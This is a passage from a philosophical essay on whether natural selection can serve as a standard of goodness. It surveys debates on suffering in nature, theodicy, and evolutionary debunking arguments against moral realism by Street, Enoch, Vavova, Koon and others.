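Cobb would rather befriend nature than fight it. He argues that love of family is the root of what Williams calls selfishness, but that people can extend it until they think of humanity as a family of families. Williams welcomes Cobb's admission that this takes "unremitting" effort, and says this is the struggle Huxley had in mind. He adds that selection for helping relatives also favours neglecting or abusing stepchildren.

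Ralph Burhoe, the founding editor of *Zygon*, goes furthest in defending selection. In *On "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective" by George C. Williams* (1988), he says that the "selfishness" of genes is both necessary and good, because no living thing could exist unless its genes preserved and copied their information faithfully. He borrows the mathematician Jacob Bronowski's idea that matter tends to settle into stable arrangements, such as atoms, cells and societies, which then serve as the parts of more complex ones. Burhoe finds it encouraging that the laws of nature made us, and thinks we will improve our ethics by adapting to them.

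But the smallpox virus also copied its genes faithfully, and killed hundreds of millions of people as a result. Accurate copying makes both good lives and deadly viruses possible, so it can't be what makes the good lives good. Williams sees no reason to expect evolution to move towards anything we would find morally better. He says Burhoe may be confusing evolution with the growth of an embryo, which can correct a disturbance and return to its course, while evolution has no course to return to. Williams is no more hopeful about culture, where he expects superior military technology to win more often than superior morality, and where cigarette smoking spread very successfully and left "a trail of corpses".

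According to Williams, Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who had watched the langurs at Abu, was the only one of the four who didn't defend evolution. Hrdy's (1988) *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature* begins with the novelist C. P. Snow's remark that if baboons learned to talk, their first words would be "stiff with moral indignation". Hrdy admires the heroism of people who rebel against their genes, but thinks their task very nearly impossible. She doubts that anyone could design a widely acceptable morality that owes nothing to our long history of favouring ourselves and our relatives. She could be right to doubt that Huxley's fight can succeed even if Williams is right about nature.

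### Rolston and Callicott on pain in a valuable order

Many environmental philosophers want to protect nature for its own sake, which gives them a different reason to resist Williams. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, the American philosopher J. Baird Callicott describes finding intrinsic value in nature as the defining problem of environmental ethics. If nature has none, the field is only a branch of ethics between humans.

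Callicott developed the "land ethic" of the forester Aldo Leopold, who held that an act is right if it tends to keep a community of living things whole, stable and beautiful. In his 1980 essay "Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair", he wrote that pain is "primarily information" and that a mammal that couldn't feel it would have a fatal defect. He compared people who want to abolish pain to a tyrant who executes messengers for bringing bad news. He later regretted how harshly he had treated the defenders of animals.

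Pain carries information, as people born without it show. But a man who already knows his leg is broken still has a reason to want the pain to stop. The information is no use to a gazelle in its last minute or to an old elephant without teeth.

Holmes Rolston accepts that pain is bad. In *Disvalues in nature* (1992), he examines predation, parasitism, waste, suffering and other things that people hold against nature, and argues that they belong to a larger, valuable system. Predators live by hurting other animals, but predation also helped make gazelles fast and alert. The philosopher Frederick Ferré called this the "painful good" ethic, and criticised both it and Callicott's land ethic (Ferré, 1993).

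Rolston's *Disvalues in Nature* also uses the term "negative naturalistic fallacy" for inferring from how nature is that it ought not to be that way. He thinks consistency requires anyone who finds real badness in nature to be prepared to find real goodness there too. This seems right, because if a gazelle's pain counts against nature, then a cheetah cub's pleasure in eating the gazelle counts in nature's favour.

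But counting both doesn't tell us which is greater. Rolston could answer that the value of the whole system is more than the sum of what its animals feel. Even so, the slow gazelle that a cheetah caught a million years ago gained nothing from the speed of today's gazelles. Someone can agree that the system is magnificent and still think that it was bad for its victims.

Rolston (2003), in *Naturalizing and Systematizing Evil*, describes the opposite view, that asking whether evolution is good or evil is like asking whether a tree is sad or glad. The comparison works for blame, since evolution can't be guilty any more than a tree can be sad, but it works less well for harm, because gazelles can still suffer.

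### Theologians on suffering in evolution

The judgement that nature is good on the whole matters most to people who believe that a good god created it. Harrington (2026), in *Evolution, Suffering, and the Moral Texture of Creation*, argues that suffering is part of how living things work, so believers can't treat it as an occasional malfunction. A wasp larva that hurts a caterpillar, for example, is functioning normally. Harrington also says that negative feelings are often more frequent and longer lasting than positive ones. He cites research showing that people react more strongly to bad events than to good ones, but this doesn't show that bad events are more common, in humans or in other animals.

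Harrington then considers three ways of reconciling this suffering with a good creator. One is John Hick's argument that people need hardship to develop courage and compassion. Harrington replies that most suffering in the history of life happened to animals, which can't plausibly develop in this way.

Christopher Southgate argued that a process like evolution may have been the only way for God to create such a variety of creatures. He admitted that this does nothing for the individual victims. White pelicans, for example, usually lay two eggs, and the second chick is insurance against the loss of the first. If the first survives, it generally drives the second away to starve. Southgate therefore hoped for an afterlife in which creatures like the second chick could flourish. He takes the victims more seriously than those who appeal to the whole system do, but his answer relies entirely on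 the afterlife, for which biologists can offer no evidence.

Process theologians such as Cobb hold that God can persuade the world but can't control it. This removes the conflict with God's goodness by limiting God's power, much as Mill had suggested. Harrington thinks none of these replies removes the tension completely, and recommends compassion as a way to resist nature's harshness. His advice is close to Huxley's, though he doesn't call nature an enemy.

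In 1989 the philosopher Paul Draper argued that the pattern of pain and pleasure we observe in animals is much more likely if nobody, kind or cruel, arranged their lives than if a perfectly good god did. If nobody did, we should expect pain and pleasure to serve reproduction, like other parts of an animal, and to occur uselessly where they are by-products, whereas we should expect a perfectly good god to let animals feel pain only where there is a moral reason for it. Draper's conclusion supports Dawkins against believers in a benevolent designer, but it leaves open whether life is worth the suffering that comes with it.

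### What indifference to suffering proves

Williams and Cobb could both accept that selection is indifferent, that it regularly does terrible harm, and that it produced everything they love. But the indifference by itself has a consequence for anyone who takes fitness as the standard of goodness:

1. Fitness gives suffering no weight of its own. If two lives have the same effect on the spread of an animal's genes, they score the same, however much more one of them hurts.
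2. Suffering is bad in itself.
3. A complete standard of goodness gives weight to everything that is good or bad in itself.
4. Therefore fitness is not a complete standard of goodness.

Suffering can still affect fitness. A honeybee's venom hurts, which helps to drive bears away, so selection can favour causing pain. But pain affects selection only through its effect on reproduction. Anyone who thinks it is worse for an old elephant to starve than to die in her sleep, even if her relatives survive and reproduce equally well either way, is judging by a standard other than fitness.

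The conclusion is only that fitness leaves out some of what is good, so someone could accept it and still hold that having descendants is one good thing among others. To show that fitness has no value in itself, we would need other examples, such as the sperm donor with 550 children.

The claim that suffering is bad in itself is a moral one, and because of the is–ought gap, no biological discovery could establish it. Mill argued that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Moore objected that "desirable" means worth desiring, and people desire plenty of things that aren't. Likewise, people's aversion to something doesn't show that it is bad, since they can be averse to things that do them no harm.

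A better way to test the claim is to ask whether you would have a reason to want a bad toothache to stop even if it had no further effects. Most people find it obvious that they would. Pain can still be worth enduring, since an hour at the dentist may prevent months of worse pain. Some philosophers think that a murderer's suffering is good if he deserves it. They can limit the claim to undeserved suffering and the argument will still work, because no caterpillar deserves to be eaten alive.

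A few people have denied that pain is bad. The Stoics taught that only vice is bad, and Cicero tells how the philosopher Posidonius, lecturing in great pain, told the pain that he would never admit it was an evil. Someone who believes that fitness is what makes things good could consistently deny it too, and an argument that assumes pain is bad would not refute him.

Someone who judges what is good by fitness would still have to explain why fitness should guide what we do. He might say that people who ignore it die out, which is often true. The Shakers, an American religious community that forbids sex, have dwindled to a handful of members, but that doesn't show that they were wrong about how to live. He might say instead that fitness simply matters, just as we say that suffering is simply bad. But he would presumably want an anaesthetic for an operation, even if it made no difference to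 how many children he had. If he thinks he has a good reason to ask for it, he already accepts that pain matters apart from fitness. If he calls his wish for it a weakness, his view is consistent, but few people will share it.

A gazelle's pain can matter a great deal even though natural selection is indifferent to it. Bathroom scales give the same reading whether or not the person standing on them has a migraine, but nobody concludes that migraines don't matter. Some people do infer from selection's indifference that the gazelle's pain can't matter much. Their inference needs the premise that whatever selection is indifferent to is unimportant, which someone would accept only if he already took fitness as a complete standard.

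Dawkins makes a related claim, that the universe has just the properties we should expect if there is, at bottom, "no evil and no good". He may be right that there are no moral truths, but a moral realist doesn't expect the badness of pain to stop genes from spreading. If we should expect selection to ignore suffering on both views, then the fact that it does is not evidence for either.

### Whether to intervene

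The philosopher Ty Raterman shows how someone can think suffering in nature is bad without concluding that people should prevent it. In *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation*, Raterman (2008) says we should regret that some animals have to eat others, because predation hurts the prey and frustrates its desires, and because compassion requires us to regret it. He thinks a world without predation would in a meaningful sense be better, but says nobody wants predators to starve. Hettinger (1994) thinks environmentalists are right to value predation, and suspects that activists who condemn humans for taking part in it hate nature.

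Ruse holds the opposite combination of views. He thinks the products of evolution are morally neutral, yet says we have a duty to fight diseases because they harm people we have obligations to. So whether nature is evil or neutral doesn't settle whether we should act against what it produces.

It leaves out what an intervention would do. Suppose someone protects the frog eggs in a pond from predators. The pond still has food for only a few adults, so most of the young will now die later, as tadpoles or small frogs. If eggs can't feel anything and tadpoles can, protecting the eggs has increased suffering. People who want to help also have to ask whether they could do more good elsewhere, and whether wild animals have a claim to be left alone.

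The screwworm is a fly whose maggots eat the living flesh of cattle, deer and sometimes people. In the 1950s, American scientists began releasing huge numbers of sterile males. Females that mated with them laid eggs that didn't hatch, and the fly eventually disappeared from the United States for decades. The government did this to protect cattle, but it also spared deer a horrible death. Most people would approve of getting rid of the fly, whether they side with Williams or with Cobb. But deer became more numerous in Texas once the flies were gone. We would have to know how the extra deer lived and died to tell whether deer suffered less overall.

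## Whether values that selection produced can judge it

T. H. Huxley wanted people to fight the cosmic process, but he knew that it had also produced their wish to fight it. In the preface to the 1894 edition of his lecture, he called it an apparent paradox that our ethical nature comes from cosmic nature and yet is "at enmity with its parent". People can feel horror at what wasp larvae do to caterpillars only because of a long history of selection. Ruse objected that if selection is as bad as Williams thinks, it may seem odd to trust a moral sense that it produced.

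In a note to the lecture, Huxley compared ethics to the governor of a steam engine, a device that reduces the flow of steam when the engine runs too fast. The governor is part of the engine and runs on its power, yet it holds the engine back. So a process can, without contradiction, produce something that works against it. But an engineer adds a governor on purpose, and nobody gave humans sympathy to restrain selection. Huxley's comparison doesn't explain how selection produced people who criticise it, or why anyone should listen to them.

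### How selection produced its own critics

Williams thinks our ability to judge selection arose by accident. Selection favoured brains that could plan, talk and keep track of other people, and those brains can also ask whether selection is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view, on which our capacity for moral judgement is a by-product of general intelligence. Reading is a clearer case of a by-product, and nobody thinks less of a book because of it. Koon points out that writing is too recent for selection to have done much to adapt us to it, so we read with abilities that evolved for speech.

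An accident may explain why we can criticise selection, but not why so many people have come to care about strangers and animals. Peter Singer's explanation in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) is that our ancestors, who already cared about relatives and people who returned favours, began to justify their conduct to one another. A hunter who takes the largest share of the meat can't satisfy the others by saying he deserves it because he is himself. He has to give a reason they could accept, such as that he took the greatest risk, and he must then give up the largest share when someone else takes a greater risk. Once people are used to giving such reasons, somebody may ask why the reasons should apply only within the group. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step on it can't tell in advance how far it will take them.

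But consistency alone doesn't require anyone to care about strangers. A villager can say that everyone should put his own village first, and accept that people in the next village will treat him accordingly. To care about strangers, he has to think that their suffering matters because it is suffering, and logic alone doesn't establish that. People can also become less generous again. The encyclopedia describes the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell's theory that humans evolved to include outsiders when conditions are safe and to become tribal when they see signs of threat, such as disease or competition.

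Yudkowsky's explanation relies less on reasoning. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he writes that selection's single criterion broke up into "a thousand shards of desire". People carry out adaptations, so they love their children, sugar and music without wanting fitness itself. Some evolved tastes, such as those for novelty and challenge, make a life devoted to fitness look dull. He grants that selection produced these tastes too, and replies, "So what?" He also thinks that after another billion years of selection, our descendants might have wanted only to reproduce, like the aliens in the novel *The Mote in God's Eye*.

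All three explanations could be partly true. A woman distressed by a gazelle's death may feel pity because her ancestors pitied their infants, and may extend that pity to gazelles because of arguments she has heard about animals.

### What the origin of a value settles

Suppose a card sharp teaches his daughter arithmetic so that she can help him cheat, and she later uses it to work out that he has been keeping more than his share. He is the reason she can do the sums, but they are about the money, and he doesn't determine the answers. In the same way, selection may explain why a woman pities a gazelle, but she wants its pain to stop, and she needn't limit her pity to creatures that share her genes.

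Suppose the card sharp also taught his daughter that red-haired men bring bad luck, because a red-haired man once caught him cheating. When she finds out where this belief came from, she should drop it unless she has other evidence. Its origin removes her only reason for thinking it true, though it doesn't prove it false. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. She can check her arithmetic by counting the coins, but it is harder to say how anyone could check that suffering is bad, and some philosophers think that our moral beliefs are more like her belief about red-haired men.

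### Ruse on the illusion of ethics

When Ruse calls ethics an illusion, he means that our moral feelings are real and we are wrong only in believing that something outside us justifies them. This mistake is useful because it gives people the confidence to object to wrongdoing. If a man steals his neighbour's money, the neighbour and others will object more confidently if they think the theft is wrong than if they merely dislike it. Ruse expects that morality would soon collapse if everyone thought it was only a matter of feelings.

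Ruse considers the objection that evolved beliefs can still be true, since we also evolved to notice speeding trains, and trains are real. He thinks spiritualism is a better comparison. During the First World War, many bereaved families visited spiritualists and came away believing they had heard from their dead sons. Once we understand what grief can make people hear, we can explain their experience without supposing that the dead spoke. Ruse thinks the benefits of cooperation likewise explain our moral beliefs without supposing that there are moral truths.

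But people could check the spiritualists' claims in other ways. Ruse mentions that some families received messages from supposedly dead soldiers who turned out to be alive in field hospitals. Nobody has shown moral beliefs to be false in that way. If we can explain a belief without mentioning the thing people believe in, we lose one reason to think that thing exists, but it may still exist.

Ruse also imagines humans with a different morality, which he names after John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s. According to Ruse, Dulles felt it was his duty to hate the Russians and knew they hated him, and this mutual hatred kept a kind of peace. Humans might have evolved to feel obliged to hate their neighbours, and fear of retaliation might have made them cooperate well enough. If there is an objective morality, either they or we are wrong about it, and might never find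 out. Ruse thinks an objective morality would have to reveal itself to decent people who looked hard enough, so he concludes that there isn't one. A realist can reject this condition, since there may be mathematical truths that nobody will ever discover. But she then has to explain why she thinks we happened to evolve the correct morality.

### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) developed this worry into an argument against realism, the view that some values or reasons, moral or not, don't depend on any of our attitudes.

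Street starts by observing that people across cultures tend to think they have a reason to do what helps them survive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. Creatures who believed the reverse, and who took someone's kindness as a reason to harm him, would leave few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem drawn to do some of these things, such as helping a chimpanzee that has groomed them. Street thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation called for some response, as a bird may feel drawn to feed its young, rather than whole moral beliefs. She thinks these tendencies influenced what people later judged, but admits that the details are speculative.

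A realist has to say how these influences are related to the moral truths. She may say they aren't related at all. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the boat's course, which might get it there, but only by an extraordinary coincidence. If selection pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, most of them are probably wrong, and we would have to doubt even that it is wrong to torture children.

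Street supports her claim about coincidence partly by pointing to the huge number of possible moralities. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, objects that this has nothing to do with evolution, and that a similar argument would threaten all our other beliefs as well. She describes two people who might make you doubt that a wall is green. A sceptic says that all your senses might be deceiving you, but hasn't done any tests. An optometrist has tested you and says that you are probably colour-blind. Vavova thinks a debunker should try to be like the optometrist, and offers this version of the argument:

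1. Moral truths don't depend on our attitudes.
2. Selection has influenced our moral beliefs.
3. Selection favours moral beliefs for their effects on fitness, not for their truth.
4. The beliefs that raise fitness differ from the moral truths.
5. So we have good reason to think that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken.

Realists can instead say that selection did track the moral truths. Derek Parfit suggested that selection gave humans the ability to respond to reasons just as it gave cheetahs their speed. Something like this is true of eyesight, because an animal that sees a cliff where there is one is less likely to fall off. But Street thinks it is bad science to say the same about morality. Suppose people who felt they ought to feed their children left more descendants. We can explain this by saying that the feeling led them to feed their children, and that fed children survive. Adding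 that they really ought to have done so, and that they grasped this truth, complicates the explanation without better explaining who survived. The simpler explanation also covers tendencies that realists wouldn't want to call insights, such as contempt for outsiders.

In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to tracking fail. A defender of tracking still has to explain how grasping a moral truth helped anyone to reproduce. David Copp answers that moral truths depend on which rules would enable a society to meet its needs, such as stable cooperation and peace with its neighbours. Selection made people better at cooperating, so on this view their moral beliefs would often be about right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Street replies that Copp relies on his own moral intuitions to choose this theory, and that those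 intuitions evolved too.

Taking fitness as the standard of goodness doesn't escape the dilemma, because it wouldn't show that we can trust our evolved moral beliefs. If being good were the same as raising fitness, selection would have been tracking goodness all along, but it didn't make people believe that fitness is what matters. Many people see nothing wrong with contraception, and few would admire the Dutch sperm donor. If goodness were fitness, many of our evolved moral beliefs would be false.

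### Enoch's reply

The philosopher David Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists owe us an account of how we could know moral truths. But he doesn't claim that selection tracked them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Survival or reproductive success is "at least somewhat good".
2. Selection favoured people whose beliefs about what to do led them to survive and reproduce.
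3. If something is good, there is usually some reason to do what promotes it.
4. So the beliefs that selection favoured will often be true, at least roughly.

For example, selection favoured parents who believed they should feed their children. Feeding children keeps them alive, which is good, so the belief is roughly true, although its truth played no part in making it common. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation because a third thing, here survival, connects our beliefs with the truth. Enoch admits that some luck remains, since selection might have pushed us towards something worthless. But one piece of luck is easier to accept than a separate piece for every moral belief. He can also say that people have improved on these beliefs by reasoning about them.

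None of this makes fitness the standard of goodness. A compass helps a sailor because magnetic north is close to true north in many places, but she corrects for the difference where there is one. Similarly, Enoch thinks that what selection favoured has often been good, but the two can still differ a great deal. His first step is a moral claim that he doesn't derive from biology, and by saying "somewhat good" he leaves room for other things that matter more. He could think it is good in one way that the sperm donor has so many children, and still condemn the lies.

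Enoch's first step, that survival or reproductive success is good, is ambiguous because one can occur without the other. A honeybee that stings a bear dies but may raise her inclusive fitness, and couples who use contraception have fewer children without putting their survival at risk. Most people will agree that survival is good, but selection doesn't always favour it. Selection usually does favour reproductive success, but fewer people will agree that having more descendants is better. Enoch's argument is most convincing for beliefs that promoted both survival and reproduction, such as the belief that parents should keep their children alive.

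### Whether Enoch can start from a moral belief

Critics say that Enoch's first step is the kind of belief in dispute. Koon illustrates the problem with a man called Alex, whose colleague says she has put a drug in his coffee. The drug makes half of those who take it see imaginary geese. Alex later sees three geese in a field and concludes that he isn't hallucinating, because hallucinated geese would be imaginary and he can see these ones.

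Some invented figures show how badly Alex is reasoning. Suppose geese are in the field one evening in ten, and anyone affected by the drug is certain to see some. Before he looked, the chance that the drug had affected him was 50 per cent. Now that he has seen geese, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent.

If selection would have made survival seem good to us whether or not it was, its seeming good doesn't show that it is. Koon argues that when we have reason to doubt one of our abilities, we should set aside the beliefs it gives us and look at independent evidence. According to Koon, we have no such evidence in ethics. Any check we made on our moral sense would have to rely on that same sense.

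Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, discusses the reply that some circularity is unavoidable. If you doubted your mathematical ability, you might test it by working out the 42nd decimal place of pi and comparing your result with the right answer, 9. But you would be relying on mathematical beliefs to know that 9 is right.

Andrew Moon suggested that realists could use a moral belief in their defence. Suppose a pill destroys the reasoning of 95 per cent of the people who take it. If a trustworthy scientist had already told you that you were immune, you could take the pill and go on trusting your reasoning. Klenk objects by imagining Anton, who is immune, and Bert, who isn't but clearly remembers a scientist saying that he was. They feel equally sure, so neither can tell from his own memory whether he is the immune one. Klenk also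 argues that realists aren't in the position Moon describes, partly because the scientist told you that you were immune before you took the pill, whereas nobody had moral beliefs before selection began to influence them.

Vavova thinks debunkers have a similar problem. They claim that the moral truths differ from the beliefs that raise fitness, but they need to know something about the moral truths to say so. We find the claim plausible because we think morality is about more than having descendants. If debunkers set aside every moral belief, they can't tell whether selection pushed us towards the truth or away from it. They can still say that we might be wrong, but that is a general sceptical worry that doesn't depend on evolution.

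Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, replies that we can find out that a belief is unreliable without knowing anything about its subject. If you learned that someone had chosen one of your opinions by spinning a roulette wheel, you should give it up, even if you had no idea what the right answer was. This seems right, but we already know that a roulette wheel has many numbers and few of them could be correct. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau think morality is different because some claims, such as that pain is bad, are part of what we mean by morality, so a set of rules for spreading pain wouldn't be a rival morality.

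Koon also answers the objection that debunkers undermine themselves by relying on principles about when to give up a belief, since evolution influenced those principles too. If this objection worked, someone who learned that all her thinking about what she ought to do or believe was impaired could still keep every moral belief she had. Koon is less confident about the rule that only independent evidence counts. If the philosopher Thomas Kelly is right that we should weigh all our evidence, our moral intuitions may count as evidence even while we are wondering whether to trust them.

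So Enoch's argument may help someone who trusts at least some of her moral beliefs, because it shows that she can learn about evolution without giving them up. It is of little help to someone who trusts none of them.

### Dying elephants and dutiful bees

Enoch's argument is compatible with pain being bad in itself, but doesn't support that belief. If survival is good, avoiding pain is good when it keeps an animal alive. An old elephant's hunger can no longer keep her alive, so the goodness of survival gives us no reason to think her hunger is bad.

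Knut Skarsaune proposed starting from the badness of pain instead. In Vavova's version of this argument, selection favours creatures that are good at surviving, who will also be good at avoiding pain. Since pain is bad, selection has given them tendencies that fit the truth. This is closer to what a critic of selection needs, but it explains only why animals avoid their own pain. A male langur can do that while he kills an infant. To object to the killing, we have to think that the infant's pain is bad too, which takes something like Singer's reasoning.

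Street argues that pain doesn't help realists. In her view, pain is bad only because of how the creature in pain reacts to it, and that reaction is itself an evaluative attitude. Skarsaune replies that realists claim only that good and bad don't depend on our beliefs and judgements, and that realists can let them depend on feelings. On either view, the elephant's misery can be bad because of what it is like for her, and we don't need to mention her fitness to explain why.

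In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin imagined people who lived like hive bees, among whom unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. McKay (2023) mentions a similar case in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*. A philosopher among Darwin's bee-like people could argue as Enoch does: reproductive success is at least somewhat good, and selection favoured the belief that sisters should kill their brothers because it promoted reproductive success, so the belief is roughly true. Enoch could answer that the killing serves something good but is still wrong, because the brothers' lives matter more. But that answer relies on moral beliefs the bee philosopher doesn't share. We can't use the premise that reproductive success is at least somewhat good to decide who is right, because any morality that selection favoured will have promoted reproductive success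 among the creatures that had it.

Philosophers still debate how to understand disagreements like this. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Timothy Williamson says that two groups who draw different distinctions may still disagree about which distinction is more natural. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane compares them to two communities of inquirers who treat different terms as basic. For example, we might talk about what is good and the bee people about what is "hive-good", and both groups could be saying true things. Clarke-Doane accepts the comparison with science up to a point, but says conclusions about what we should do are different. This difference seems important for the bee people, because even if being hive-good turned out to be the more natural property, a sister could know this and still wonder whether to kill her brother.

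William FitzPatrick, the critic of Foot, hopes that careful thought can free us from the beliefs we started with. People have learned quantum field theory, though it never helped their distant ancestors survive. FitzPatrick thinks that in the same way we can see that the Taliban's treatment of girls is wrong because it is cruel and unjust. McKay replies that our thinking about right and wrong has to start somewhere, and that it starts from evolved feelings about things like cruelty. He compares this to a scientist with inaccurate data, whose assistant assures him that he will reach the right conclusions if he thinks carefully enough. Physicists can run new experiments when they suspect their data are bad. The nearest thing in ethics is to consider another case, but our reaction to it may depend on the same feelings.

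In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that at least one moral principle escapes this problem, namely that each individual's good matters as much as anyone else's. They thought selection was unlikely to favour people who believed this, so we probably discovered it by reasoning. Kahane replied that we also need to know what is good for individuals, and that evolution can explain why we value things like pleasure and freedom from pain. If both points are right, debunkers may find it easier to attack the belief that suffering is bad than the belief that a stranger's suffering counts as much as our own, although most people would have expected the opposite.

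### What realists and anti-realists offer instead of fitness

We cannot use a debunking argument to dismiss our sympathy for dying animals while keeping fitness as the only standard. Evolution can explain why we think survival and children are good at least as easily as it explains why we think suffering is bad, so a debunking argument strong enough to make us give up our concern for suffering would also remove our reasons for thinking that survival and children matter.

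*Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, by Björnsson and Francén Olinder, describes Enoch's alternative. He thinks our moral judgements represent objective moral truths, which we can't reduce to truths of any other kind. If he is right, pain could be bad even if every creature that evolved was indifferent to the pain of others, and what selection favoured would have no special authority. Copp is also a realist, but he would ask what a society needs in order to cooperate and live in peace.

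Street thinks that what we have reason to do depends on what we value, once we have thought it through. On her view, moral truths depend on our values, which selection helped to produce, so she doesn't have to explain a coincidence. A standard that depends on these values still isn't the same as fitness, because people value their children, their friends and freedom from pain. People can even use that standard to criticise their own evolved tendencies. For example, a woman who cares about fairness may notice that she favours people who look like her, and decide to stop.

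Ruse thinks we have nothing beyond our moral feelings to appeal to, and Koon also suggests that morality may be an illusion. If it is, a moral duty to spread our genes would be as much an illusion as the moral badness of pain.

Realists and anti-realists would probably disagree about the people Yudkowsky imagines, who care only about their inclusive fitness. Enoch could say that they are missing most of what is good, and that they have a reason to help a stranger in pain even though they don't want to. Street would have to say that if they value only fitness, even after careful reflection, they have reason to pursue it, but because they want descendants, not because selection favoured that desire. On her view, if one of them were born wanting only to play the piano, she would have as much reason to practise as the others have to have children.
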